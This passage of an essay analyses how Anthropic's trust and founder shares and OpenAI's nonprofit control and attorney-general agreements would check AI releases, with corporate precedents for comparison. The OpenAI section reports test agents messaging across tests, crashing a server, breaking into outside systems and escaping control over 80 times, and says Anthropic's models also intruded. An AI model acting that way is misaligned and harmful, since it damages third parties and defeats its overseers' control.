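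The Class E shares offer a likely explanation. Popular AI reports that they vote on "specified protections", and a change to the trust would fit that description. If so, employees have a real check on the founders, but not a very independent one, because their wealth depends on Anthropic's share price and their managers report to one of the founders.

It also matters whether the rule for dissolving the trust is in the charter or the trust agreement. If dissolution requires an ordinary charter amendment, the board must propose it first, and four directors chosen by the trust could refuse. If the trust agreement allows the founders and shareholders to act directly, the board's refusal won't stop them.

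### When founders disagree or leave

If most of the founders can't agree on a vote, the Class F share's votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favour a resolution, 60% of the Class F votes do too, and the resolution gets 60% overall. An investor with a tenth of Class A would in effect have 10% of the total vote (4.99% from the shares and 5.01% from the matching part of Class F), twice the usual figure. A deadlock among the founders therefore gives public investors power they normally lack.

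As founders leave, fewer people control the same 50.1%. Six founders would still need four votes for a majority and could split 3–3. With five left, three could decide, and with three left, two could outvote all the other shareholders. The Class F share ends only after Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The trust's share has no end date. Once the Class F share is gone, the trust would still elect a majority of the directors, and Class A holders would elect the rest. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. According to KSL, the board would also become staggered, which normally means shareholders elect only some of the directors each year. That would make it harder for a new investor to take the Class A seats quickly.

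Anyone relying on the trust for decades would also need to know whether removing it requires the consent of all seven named founders or only those still in Founder LLC. Under the first rule, the death of one founder would make the trust permanent. Under the second, each departure removes a possible veto and makes the trust easier to dissolve.

### A dispute over a release

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model. The trust's four directors want three months of further tests. Amodei and the other two directors want to release it now, and all seven founders agree with them.

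The trust's directors have to act first, because management can release the model unless the board stops it. They can vote 4–3 to order a delay. If Amodei disobeys, the same majority can dismiss him as chief executive, but he would keep his board seat because only the founders' side can remove him from it. If one of the four directors sides with him, the vote fails, and the trustees would have to replace that director. The trustees could do this in a day, because Delaware law lets the only holder of a class of shares act in writing without a meeting, unless the charter forbids it. They should have a successor ready, because if they left the seat empty, the board would be tied and Amodei might have the deciding vote.

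The founders cannot simply vote the four directors out. Under Delaware law, the general shareholders could remove them only for cause, and asking for more safety tests would almost certainly not count as cause. The founders also cannot amend the charter in the ordinary way, because the board would have to propose the amendment.

Changing the bylaws looks more promising. Delaware law allows bylaws to require more than a simple majority for board decisions, and lets shareholders change bylaws without the board. Unless Anthropic's charter prevents it, the founders could use their 50.1% to require five votes out of seven, and the trust's four directors could no longer make board decisions alone. The directors could argue in court that the bylaw unfairly defeats the trust's rights. A judge might well agree, but the case would take time. Setting the board's voting rules in the charter would close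 this gap.

The founders' strongest move is to dissolve the trust. Once Class T was gone, they could presumably use their 50.1% to elect the whole board. To dissolve the trust, they would need to agree unanimously, win the shareholder vote and send investors the usual documents, which could easily take two or three months. By then the three months of tests would be almost over, so this move would be more useful in a long conflict than against a single short delay. But the founders could threaten it on the first day, and a director who expected to lose eventually might give in immediately.

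Lawsuits would help them less. A court would probably defer to the four directors' judgment of the danger to the public. The company or large, long-standing shareholders could sue the trustees, but the trust exists partly to choose directors who take such dangers seriously.

The founders and staff could also threaten to resign. If they did resign, the company could have nobody left to run it, even if the trust's directors won every vote. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back four days later after an employee revolt and pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Anthropic's employees have more to lose than most, since their $232 billion averages about $44 million each and a long delay could reduce it considerably.

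If the four directors stayed united, the trust would probably get its three months. It would be much less likely to win a year-long dispute if the founders were also all united and had the employees' support.

Amodei might instead want to delay a model while the trust's directors, worried about rivals, wanted to release it. He could hold the model back for as long as the board let him, but four directors could order him to release it or replace him with someone who would. The founders' 50.1% would not directly help him, because shareholders don't decide on releases. This case deserves more attention than it gets, because Amodei announced the company's delay in November.

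### The company's case and its critics

Shareholders normally choose a company's directors, even in a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how the company instead gives that choice to trustees with no financial interest in it. Morley and colleagues call the trust Anthropic's main innovation. When the trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, Anthropic described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI.

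Anthropic separately defends the founders' power on the grounds that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Reuters contrasts Amodei, who needs three other founders to win a Founder LLC vote, with Elon Musk, who holds concentrated power at SpaceX. The founders' 50.1% of voting rights also makes a hostile takeover harder, as Anthropic acknowledges, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. A buyer who wanted faster releases could not get control by buying shares on the market.

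This argument deals well with pressure from outside investors but doesn't address pressure on the founders. Reuters quotes Anthropic's warning that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests. The founders' share prevents other shareholders from blocking such decisions, but it doesn't oblige the founders to make them.

Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, made a stronger argument in 2023. When investors asked him whether OpenAI's crisis could happen at Anthropic, he told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. One difference was that OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, while Anthropic's must take shareholders' interests into account. Anthropic's structure may make a similar crisis less likely, but the trust's directors could still dismiss Amodei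 suddenly by four votes to three, and his colleagues could still revolt.

Tallarita considers almost the same dispute as the one above, over whether to delay a very advanced model for a couple of months. He told NPR that founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". He is right about the danger, although the alliance would have to include all seven founders and might take effect too late to prevent a short delay. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier 2026), he also discusses what would make safety precautions last when they conflict with profit. Requiring the trust's consent to each release would be one answer, because the founders would then have to act first. It would also partly answer Stavros Gadinis's objection that the trust can't determine the directors' everyday decisions.

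Sarah Kreps is more worried about competition than about votes. She told Boston 25 News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Chinese open-source models may answer dangerous questions that Claude refuses, and she asks whether Anthropic would then rethink some of its guardrails. The voting structure helps only if the founders or the trust's directors are willing to resist, so it would not stop them if both decided that the company had to loosen its safeguards to survive.

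Mowshowitz sees the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its four members in late October were Bernanke; Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees should have expertise, but none of the four is best known for work on it. The company explained Bernanke's appointment mainly by pointing to AI's effects on jobs and the economy.

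The trustees' main job is to choose good directors, which doesn't require being able to train a model. Bernanke knows from the 2008 financial crisis how institutions behave under pressure, and Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security. The trustees can also ask specialists for help. But if the directors disagree about whether a model is dangerous, the trustees may have to decide within days whom to believe. It would help if at least one trustee could judge the evidence without relying on the company's staff.

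The vacancies are harder to defend, because a body that can act only through appointments needs to make them promptly. In late October the trust had only four of its five trustees, and if they decide by majority, they could split 2–2 over whether to remove a director. According to loops, existing trustees elect new ones, so the trust can fill both this seat and the empty one on the board. Finding a director without conflicts of interest takes time, but more than four months passed between Kreps's resignation and loops's post in October, and the trust had no majority on the board throughout that time.

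loops also wants Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might commit the trust to choose directors in certain ways. Neither was public in early October. Outsiders can check the charter more easily because companies file it with the state. That is how Willison (2026) could show that Anthropic's stated purpose had changed. In 2021 the company promised to develop AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", and later versions replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit. If the trust agreement remains private, the trustees, the founders and the company could weaken it without outsiders noticing.

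## OpenAI's nonprofit control and its agreements with state attorneys general

People who own no shares in Anthropic have no obvious way to enforce its charter or its trust in court. At OpenAI, state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, can also act as enforcers, because a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and they supervise nonprofits on the public's behalf. The Foundation is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, and voters in both states elect their attorney general every four years.

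A nonprofit like OpenAI's has no shareholders who could sue it for neglecting its purpose, so Delaware law makes the state's attorney general represent the nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general has similar powers over charities that operate or hold assets in the state.

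### The promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race with no time for safety. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

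The Charter's promise alone gives nobody a claim in court, because a contract needs another party and the Charter names none. The Charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements" that OpenAI has yet to make. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and how likely it was to succeed. If Lifland and his colleagues are right about the pace of AI, a rival could meet the condition soon, but a company such as Anthropic could not sue for help if OpenAI disagreed that it had met the condition.

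The attorneys general gave the Charter slightly more legal weight in 2025. OpenAI promised California that its new public benefit corporation (PBC) would publish the Charter, and promised Delaware that the PBC would use the Charter's principles. But the promise to help a rival is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and it would have to be there to bind the PBC, according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers and AI safety advocates. California could probably sue if OpenAI took the Charter off its website, but it would have much more trouble forcing OpenAI to stop competing. OpenAI's newer principles, from April 2026, leave out the promise, according to an article reposted by Index.vn, although the Charter was still online in September.

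### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. The board was entitled to do this because the nonprofit controlled the subsidiary that built and sold the models, and had no shareholders who could outvote the board. Microsoft, the largest investor, didn't have a seat on the board (The Conversation, *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*, 2026).

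Employees and investors had no vote, but they could leave or withhold money. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Many employees had also been about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. If the employees had left, the board would have controlled a company with valuable models and almost nobody to run them. By the night of 21 November the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

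The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court overruled them, but that power was only useful if the staff kept working for whoever replaced him. The directors also said very little about their reasons, which made it hard for anyone to take their side. Employees give up much less when a board refuses to release a model, since they keep their jobs and their chief executive. The crisis is therefore better evidence against relying on the power to dismiss a popular leader than against relying on a veto over releases.

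### How the attorneys general kept the nonprofit in control

Investors later got more influence by attaching conditions to their money. In late 2024 they provided $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit business. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would partly own but no longer control. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion round in 2025, could reduce its investment if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025).

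Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review in October 2024, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took part. More than 50 organisations petitioned Bonta to halt the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and that month it defended the revised plan in a letter to Bonta's office (OpenAI, 2025). In late October the attorneys general agreed not to oppose the revised plan in return for about 20 commitments.

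The process took a little over a year, about as long as California's frontier AI law took. The attorneys general could move this quickly because OpenAI needed something from them. If they had gone to court over the nonprofit's assets, the lawsuit could have lasted well beyond SoftBank's deadline.

The nonprofit still gave up a good deal. It had been entitled to all profits above a cap on investors' returns, and OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. Not For Private Gain found that both rights ended with the restructuring. Microsoft's licence had previously excluded AGI. Under the new terms, Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first (Fortune, 2025).

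### What OpenAI agreed to

The Foundation received a 26% stake in the PBC, then worth about $130 billion, but its control comes from a special class of stock called Class N (unrelated to Anthropic's Class N). This stock gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. The Foundation can also remove directors, and shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote, but they can't choose the replacements. If every share had one vote and the Foundation voted no, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support the removal (66.7 ÷ 74).

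The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the fullest public version of the terms. It reads like a contract and names a court to hear disputes, whereas many memoranda of understanding only state intent.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions | The PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns | OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security" |
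| Releases | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it | The text does not mention halting training |
| Major changes | The Foundation gives California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | Notice is not a veto |
| Reporting | The PBC publishes a report on its mission at least once a year | The text prescribes almost none of the contents |
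| Disputes | The San Francisco Superior Court decides them | No fixed penalties |

The most unusual rule covers decisions about safety or security. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance shareholders' returns against other interests, but OpenAI's certificate of incorporation bars them from considering those returns in these decisions. A director who voted for an early release because a rival was about to take OpenAI's customers would break this rule.

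A director could still vote for the same release for another reason. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and Altman has argued that the future is safer if power is "broadly distributed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who sincerely agrees could consider a wide release the safe choice. Because the rule forbids a motive, violations are hard to prove unless someone has written the motive down.

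Critics have also focused on a tax filing in which OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission description. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connects the change with the restructuring. The change may reflect the company's priorities, but it has little legal effect. The mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation is the one that binds the directors, and OpenAI agreed not to change it.

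### How a halt would work

A contract between the Foundation and the PBC gives the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety. If the PBC's managers defied a committee order to hold back a finished model, the Foundation could sue the PBC for breach of contract or replace its directors. If the Foundation did nothing, Bonta could ask the San Francisco court to enforce the agreement. He could also argue that the Foundation's directors had failed in their duties, which might matter more to them personally.

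The committee is easier to weaken. The agreement requires its chair to stay off the PBC's board, but doesn't specify how long the chair serves or who the other members are. The Foundation could replace a stubborn chair with a more accommodating one. It must tell California in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, but the agreement sets no notice period for those changes.

The extent of the committee's power is also unclear. The agreement mentions measures "up to and including halting the release" of models, which suggests the most the committee can order is a halt to a release. The committee's approval right might also cover training runs and internal tests, but that depends on a contract and a 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published. If the right doesn't cover internal tests, the committee had no power to stop the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

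The agreement protects more carefully against attempts to remove the nonprofit's control. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its business or create other shares that can elect directors. It also needs approval to change Class N rights "by way of merger or otherwise", the kind of wording that protected Avatex's shareholders. The 21 days before the Foundation consents to the most important changes begin only once California has received all the material facts, so OpenAI can't start that period with a vague letter. But the Foundation's board may decide to give up its Class N stock altogether, and Bonta would then have three weeks to decide whether to go to court.

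### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, "stole a charity". He asked the court to remove both men, undo the restructuring and make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took about 90 minutes to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury found that Musk had known as early as 2021 about the conduct he complained of. He said he would appeal. In July, IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*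 (2026) reported an appeal in a different case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of taking trade secrets.

The verdict didn't settle who may enforce a charity's mission. Musk's claims went to trial, but the finding that he sued too late sets no precedent on whether a donor can sue. American courts have traditionally left such suits to attorneys general, unless the donor reserved a right to sue when making the gift. California also gives its attorney general ten years to sue over misused charitable assets, so Bonta may still be able to act when a donor is too late.

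In Musk's suit, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. On other occasions, its requests for more information had held up a release. He said the company had not resisted. When the restructuring went through, a critic, Weissman, had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). Kolter's testimony is some evidence that it has, though the public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays were or what worried the committee.

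### The committee and the Hugging Face attack

The committee's part in the events of 2026 is mostly unknown. Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September and could not determine whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI staff had noticed agents from separate tests exchanging messages in May. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later.

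Those were safety decisions, so under the agreement the PBC's board could consider only the mission when overseeing them. The staff's bad judgment suggests that a committee of part-time directors can't supervise a company that makes such decisions every day unless someone has to bring it the important ones, though it doesn't prove that anyone put profit first. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation. The September review doesn't establish whether the committee ordered any of the pauses that summer or only heard about them.

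### Investigations and a lawsuit

Both attorneys general responded to the attack. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the start of October. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a wider inquiry into security incidents at the company. Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Jennings's office has also served a subpoena.

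On 16 November Bonta sued both the Foundation and the PBC. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that he accuses OpenAI of breaking California's unfair competition law by misleading people about the safety of its work and letting its agents into other organisations' systems. He also claims that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

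OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). He has a point, since Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations during tests. Both legal claims would also apply to Anthropic, because neither depends on OpenAI's nonprofit status. Bonta did not need the 2025 agreement to bring them.

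Bonta seeks a small fine for each violation, $2,500 from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two companies, the total would be $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, which could make the total much larger. Bonta also wants OpenAI to hand over profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it works. A court order would matter most for the next model, but no judge has yet ruled on the claims, and a full trial could take years.

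### Two boards with mostly the same people

The most serious weakness of the Foundation's control is that most of its directors also sit on the PBC's board. If the Foundation voted on whether to remove the PBC's directors for putting profit first, most of the voters would be judging their own board. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who wasn't on both boards. OpenAI had promised to add another within a year of the restructuring, and it appointed Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. That leaves nine of the Foundation's 11 directors on both boards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an advocacy review.

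Some directors also have outside business interests connected to OpenAI. According to the review, Altman and fellow director Adam D'Angelo own stakes in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. Two directors who joined in July 2026 run companies that are important OpenAI customers. The agreement requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent, but lets the PBC's board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's judgment.

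The Foundation itself has a financial reason to favour speed, because it holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the PBC's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the Foundation had $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. It can use that money for medical research and other good causes, so a conscientious director could persuade himself that faster growth serves the mission. A body that can veto dangerous releases would be better off without such a warrant.

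Shared directors have the advantage of knowing what the company is doing, while a separate board might learn of a problem from news reports. Kolter and Christiano can't outvote nine colleagues, but they can tell an attorney general what the others are ignoring.

Not For Private Gain found no sign in September that the Foundation had any staff for overseeing the PBC, and the Foundation still had no chief executive. Its chair, Bret Taylor, testified at Musk's trial that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC "ensures safety". The Foundation gave away $7.6 million in 2024 and in March 2026 pledged $1 billion over the next year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The agreement obliges the PBC to lend the Foundation staff without charge, and if the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could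 therefore ask for a team of safety researchers. The more likely obstacle is that most of the people who would have to ask also run the PBC.

### The plan to list

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to Lyn (2026), in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*. By September, reports suggested it would list in 2027 or sooner. The California agreement remains in force after the company lists, and the Foundation keeps its powers as long as it holds the Class N stock. Not For Private Gain has still asked OpenAI to confirm that these powers, and the committee's contract with the PBC, will survive the listing.

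A stock market listing would make OpenAI easier to check, because a prospectus must describe who controls the company and could reveal how much power the committee has. It would also bring in many more shareholders who want growth. They could not appoint directors, but a director who expected two thirds of them to vote for his removal might be less willing to delay a model.

### A public official as enforcer

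California Attorney General Rob Bonta can sue OpenAI without owning shares. While the company remains unlisted, shareholders need a 2% stake to sue over the balancing duty, which would be worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. An attorney general can also demand documents before suing, while Delaware has narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. Bonta represents the people a dangerous model might harm, so he doesn't have to show that the danger would hurt the share price.

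But nobody can make Bonta act. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of over 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, asked him to revisit the 2025 deal because of evidence from Musk's trial, but he was free to decline (EyesOnOpenAI (2026)). California also has a lot to lose from a quarrel with its AI companies. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI helped turn the state's multibillion-dollar deficit into a surplus, and the agreement mentions OpenAI's jobs and taxes and commits the company to keeping its headquarters in the state. Bonta's lawsuit shows that these interests don't always stop him from acting, but he sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

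Elections make the arrangement less predictable. Both parties can end the agreement at any time by consenting in writing, without a hearing or a judge's approval, so a future attorney general who thought safety rules were driving jobs to Texas could release OpenAI from all its commitments. One who wanted to be governor might instead sue over every incident. Either would have to rely on a small team of lawyers to judge technical evidence. The agreement requires the Foundation to pay for outside experts, but only to review changes that need 21 days' notice, not to assess a model.

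Other companies can't easily copy the arrangement. OpenAI accepted the terms because it wanted to reorganise a charity's assets, and Anthropic has never been a charity. It has a trust, but no public official negotiated the trustees' powers. Anthropic could volunteer for a similar agreement, though an attorney general would have less to offer in return.

Bonta's lawsuit gives him a chance to improve the agreement with OpenAI. Most such cases end in a settlement, and a judge can turn a settlement into a court order that the parties can't abandon on their own. Bonta could ask for an explicit power to halt training and internal tests, full-time staff for the safety committee, a duty to report serious incidents to the committee within a day, and fixed penalties for ignoring it. OpenAI had little reason to grant any of this once the restructuring was complete. It may have a reason now, since few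 investors will want to buy shares in a company while a state is asking a court to declare it a public nuisance.

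## Checking whether a charter commitment will last

Anthropic's trust has shared power with public shareholders only since November 2026, and OpenAI's agreement with California is about a year old. Neither arrangement has yet faced a long conflict over money. Some older companies that tried to lock in a purpose have faced such conflicts, and their records show where these arrangements fail.

### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

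When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes how the two sides divided power. Unilever filled two of the 11 seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could remove one of them only if most of the nine asked it to. The board could block any use of the trademark that it reasonably found inconsistent with the integrity of the brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and kept control of finance and operations.

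For two decades, Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board settled their disputes in private. The board says its objections saved a factory in Vermont in 2008. In July 2021, the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the businessman who sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the West Bank, against Unilever's wishes. Ben & Jerry's chief executive added a line to the announcement saying that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The website's staff reported to him, so the directors had to send their own version to NBC.

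Unilever went further in June 2022 and gave the licensee permanent rights to the Israeli business. The board sued the next month, failed to get an emergency order against the transfer, and settled in December. It sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of censoring its statements on Gaza and breaking the settlement, which Unilever denied. In 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, saying the foundation's trustees had resisted an audit. That December Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company.

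By January 2026 Magnum had removed the independent directors, according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*. Magnum denied removing anyone and argued that the directors had become "ineligible", some under term limits and others over alleged misconduct. The foundation won permission to join the lawsuit, as Marrow reported in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Magnum replied that it was only updating the company's governance in line with the 2000 agreement.

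On 21 August Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He read the agreement as giving neither the directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors (Claims Journal, 2026, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*). The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue missed payments in their own names. Five days later the company announced three new directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Co-founder Ben Cohen calls the appointments improper, while the company says they follow the agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

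The agreement had promised Ben & Jerry's a court order against breaches. But the owner controlled Ben & Jerry's, and the people who wanted an order couldn't ask for one in the company's name. A trust that guards an AI company therefore needs an explicit right to sue in its own name.

The dispute over eligibility also shows a risk for Anthropic. Delaware law lets a company's bylaws set qualifications for directors, so the founders might use their votes to exclude the trust's preferred candidates, just as they might use them to change the board's voting rules. The charter should set both the qualifications and the voting rules so that the bylaws can't change them.

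### Did the independent board make things worse?

Fried and Reiter call the result "double trouble", because the directors harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. The evidence for harm to investors is mixed. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results in those days. Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026) puts the loss over the following months at $20–26 billion, when investors were also unhappy about Unilever's failed bid for a drug company's consumer business. But at least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities because of the boycott.

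The directors more clearly failed on their own terms, since the ice cream is still on sale where they wanted to withdraw it. Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott went beyond the company's "historical" and "nonpartisan" mission, which the directors disputed. (Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.) The mission was worded so loosely that each side could accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

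The comparison with AI has limits. The Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end an existing business, which Unilever could hand to someone else. A trust that withholds consent to a new model only has to keep things as they are, as long as the company can't transfer the model's weights to a partner. Anthropic's trust also elects most of the board that appoints the chief executive, a power the Ben & Jerry's directors never had.

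In May, Fried and Reiter thought Anthropic's structure was safer for investors because a supermajority of investors could dissolve the trust. Fried expected the trustees to back off before investors used this "kill switch". Since the listing, investors can't use it unless all seven founders agree. The trustees now have less reason to fear investors and more reason to avoid a quarrel with the founders, whose decisions they may have to check.

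### Foundation-owned companies

Denmark has a much longer record of foundation-owned companies. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the brewery since the 1880s, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about three quarters of the votes at the drug company Novo Nordisk. In 2018 Steen Thomsen, a Copenhagen Business School economist who has studied such companies for decades, and three co-authors compared them with other Danish companies. The foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Advocates often cite figures from Danish data that give foundation-owned companies a 60% chance of surviving for 40 years, compared with 10% for other companies.

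Their profits hold up too, according to research summarised in the Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025). Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann studied 113 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008 and found better results where the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's managers. OpenAI's Foundation does badly on this measure, because nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

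Selection makes it hard to tell how much effect foundation ownership itself had. Founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so the weakest companies never enter the sample. Companies that need a lot of outside money are less likely to choose this form, and frontier AI companies need more than almost any others. Researchers can compare companies of similar size, age and industry, but they can't easily measure how patient or capable the founder was. Danish foundations also answer to a public authority, which Anthropic's trust does not.

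A company can also survive without its mission ever having been tested. Fried and Reiter point out that the missions of Novo Nordisk's foundation and of the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey fit well with what investors want. In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation forced out the company's chairman and six other directors because it wanted a faster commercial recovery. In 2007 the Carlsberg Foundation dropped its own requirement to own most of the brewery's capital and kept only the requirement to hold most of the votes, which made it easier to raise money for a takeover. The Danish record shows that foundations can stay in control for a century, but it is little evidence of whether they would give up most of a year's revenue to delay a product.

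### Benefit corporations and DeepMind

Public benefit corporations are too new to have much of a record. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* found very little public litigation against their directors over the company's purpose. The small number of lawsuits doesn't show that directors have kept their promises, because few shareholders can sue and courts defer to the board. People outside the company tend to use other laws. In 2021, customers of Vital Farms, an egg producer that is a public benefit corporation, sued under consumer protection law over its claims about how it treats hens.

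A company can drop its PBC status without announcing it, as Elon Musk's xAI did. Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. The company had ended the status by May 2024. CNBC found the change in state records and reported it in August 2025. A clause requiring public notice would at least have let customers and employees object in time.

Founders have the most bargaining power before they take a buyer's money, which is when Ben & Jerry's negotiated. When Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014, it promised to set up an ethics board, but neither company ever named the board's members. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought that no single corporation should control very powerful AI. Google already owned the company and paid for its researchers and computers, so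 the founders had little to offer in return. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI team.

### Do money and staff always win?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called the way listed companies lose their social commitments "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder plans to make a company more profitable by polluting, and so offers a high price for it. Each small shareholder knows that one vote won't decide the outcome, feels no responsibility for the pollution, and sells. Directors who want to keep their jobs may start polluting first, so that no bidder can promise higher profits.

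*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against the wrong people. They limited the power of shareholders but gave equity to employees and suppliers of computing power, whom the note calls "superstakeholders" because they want higher profits and the company cannot operate without them. The note's main example is the staff revolt that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI in 2023. Ordinary employees often dislike risk because they fear losing their jobs, but AI researchers can easily find new ones, so they have less reason to be cautious. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft, and Altman had said that its work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

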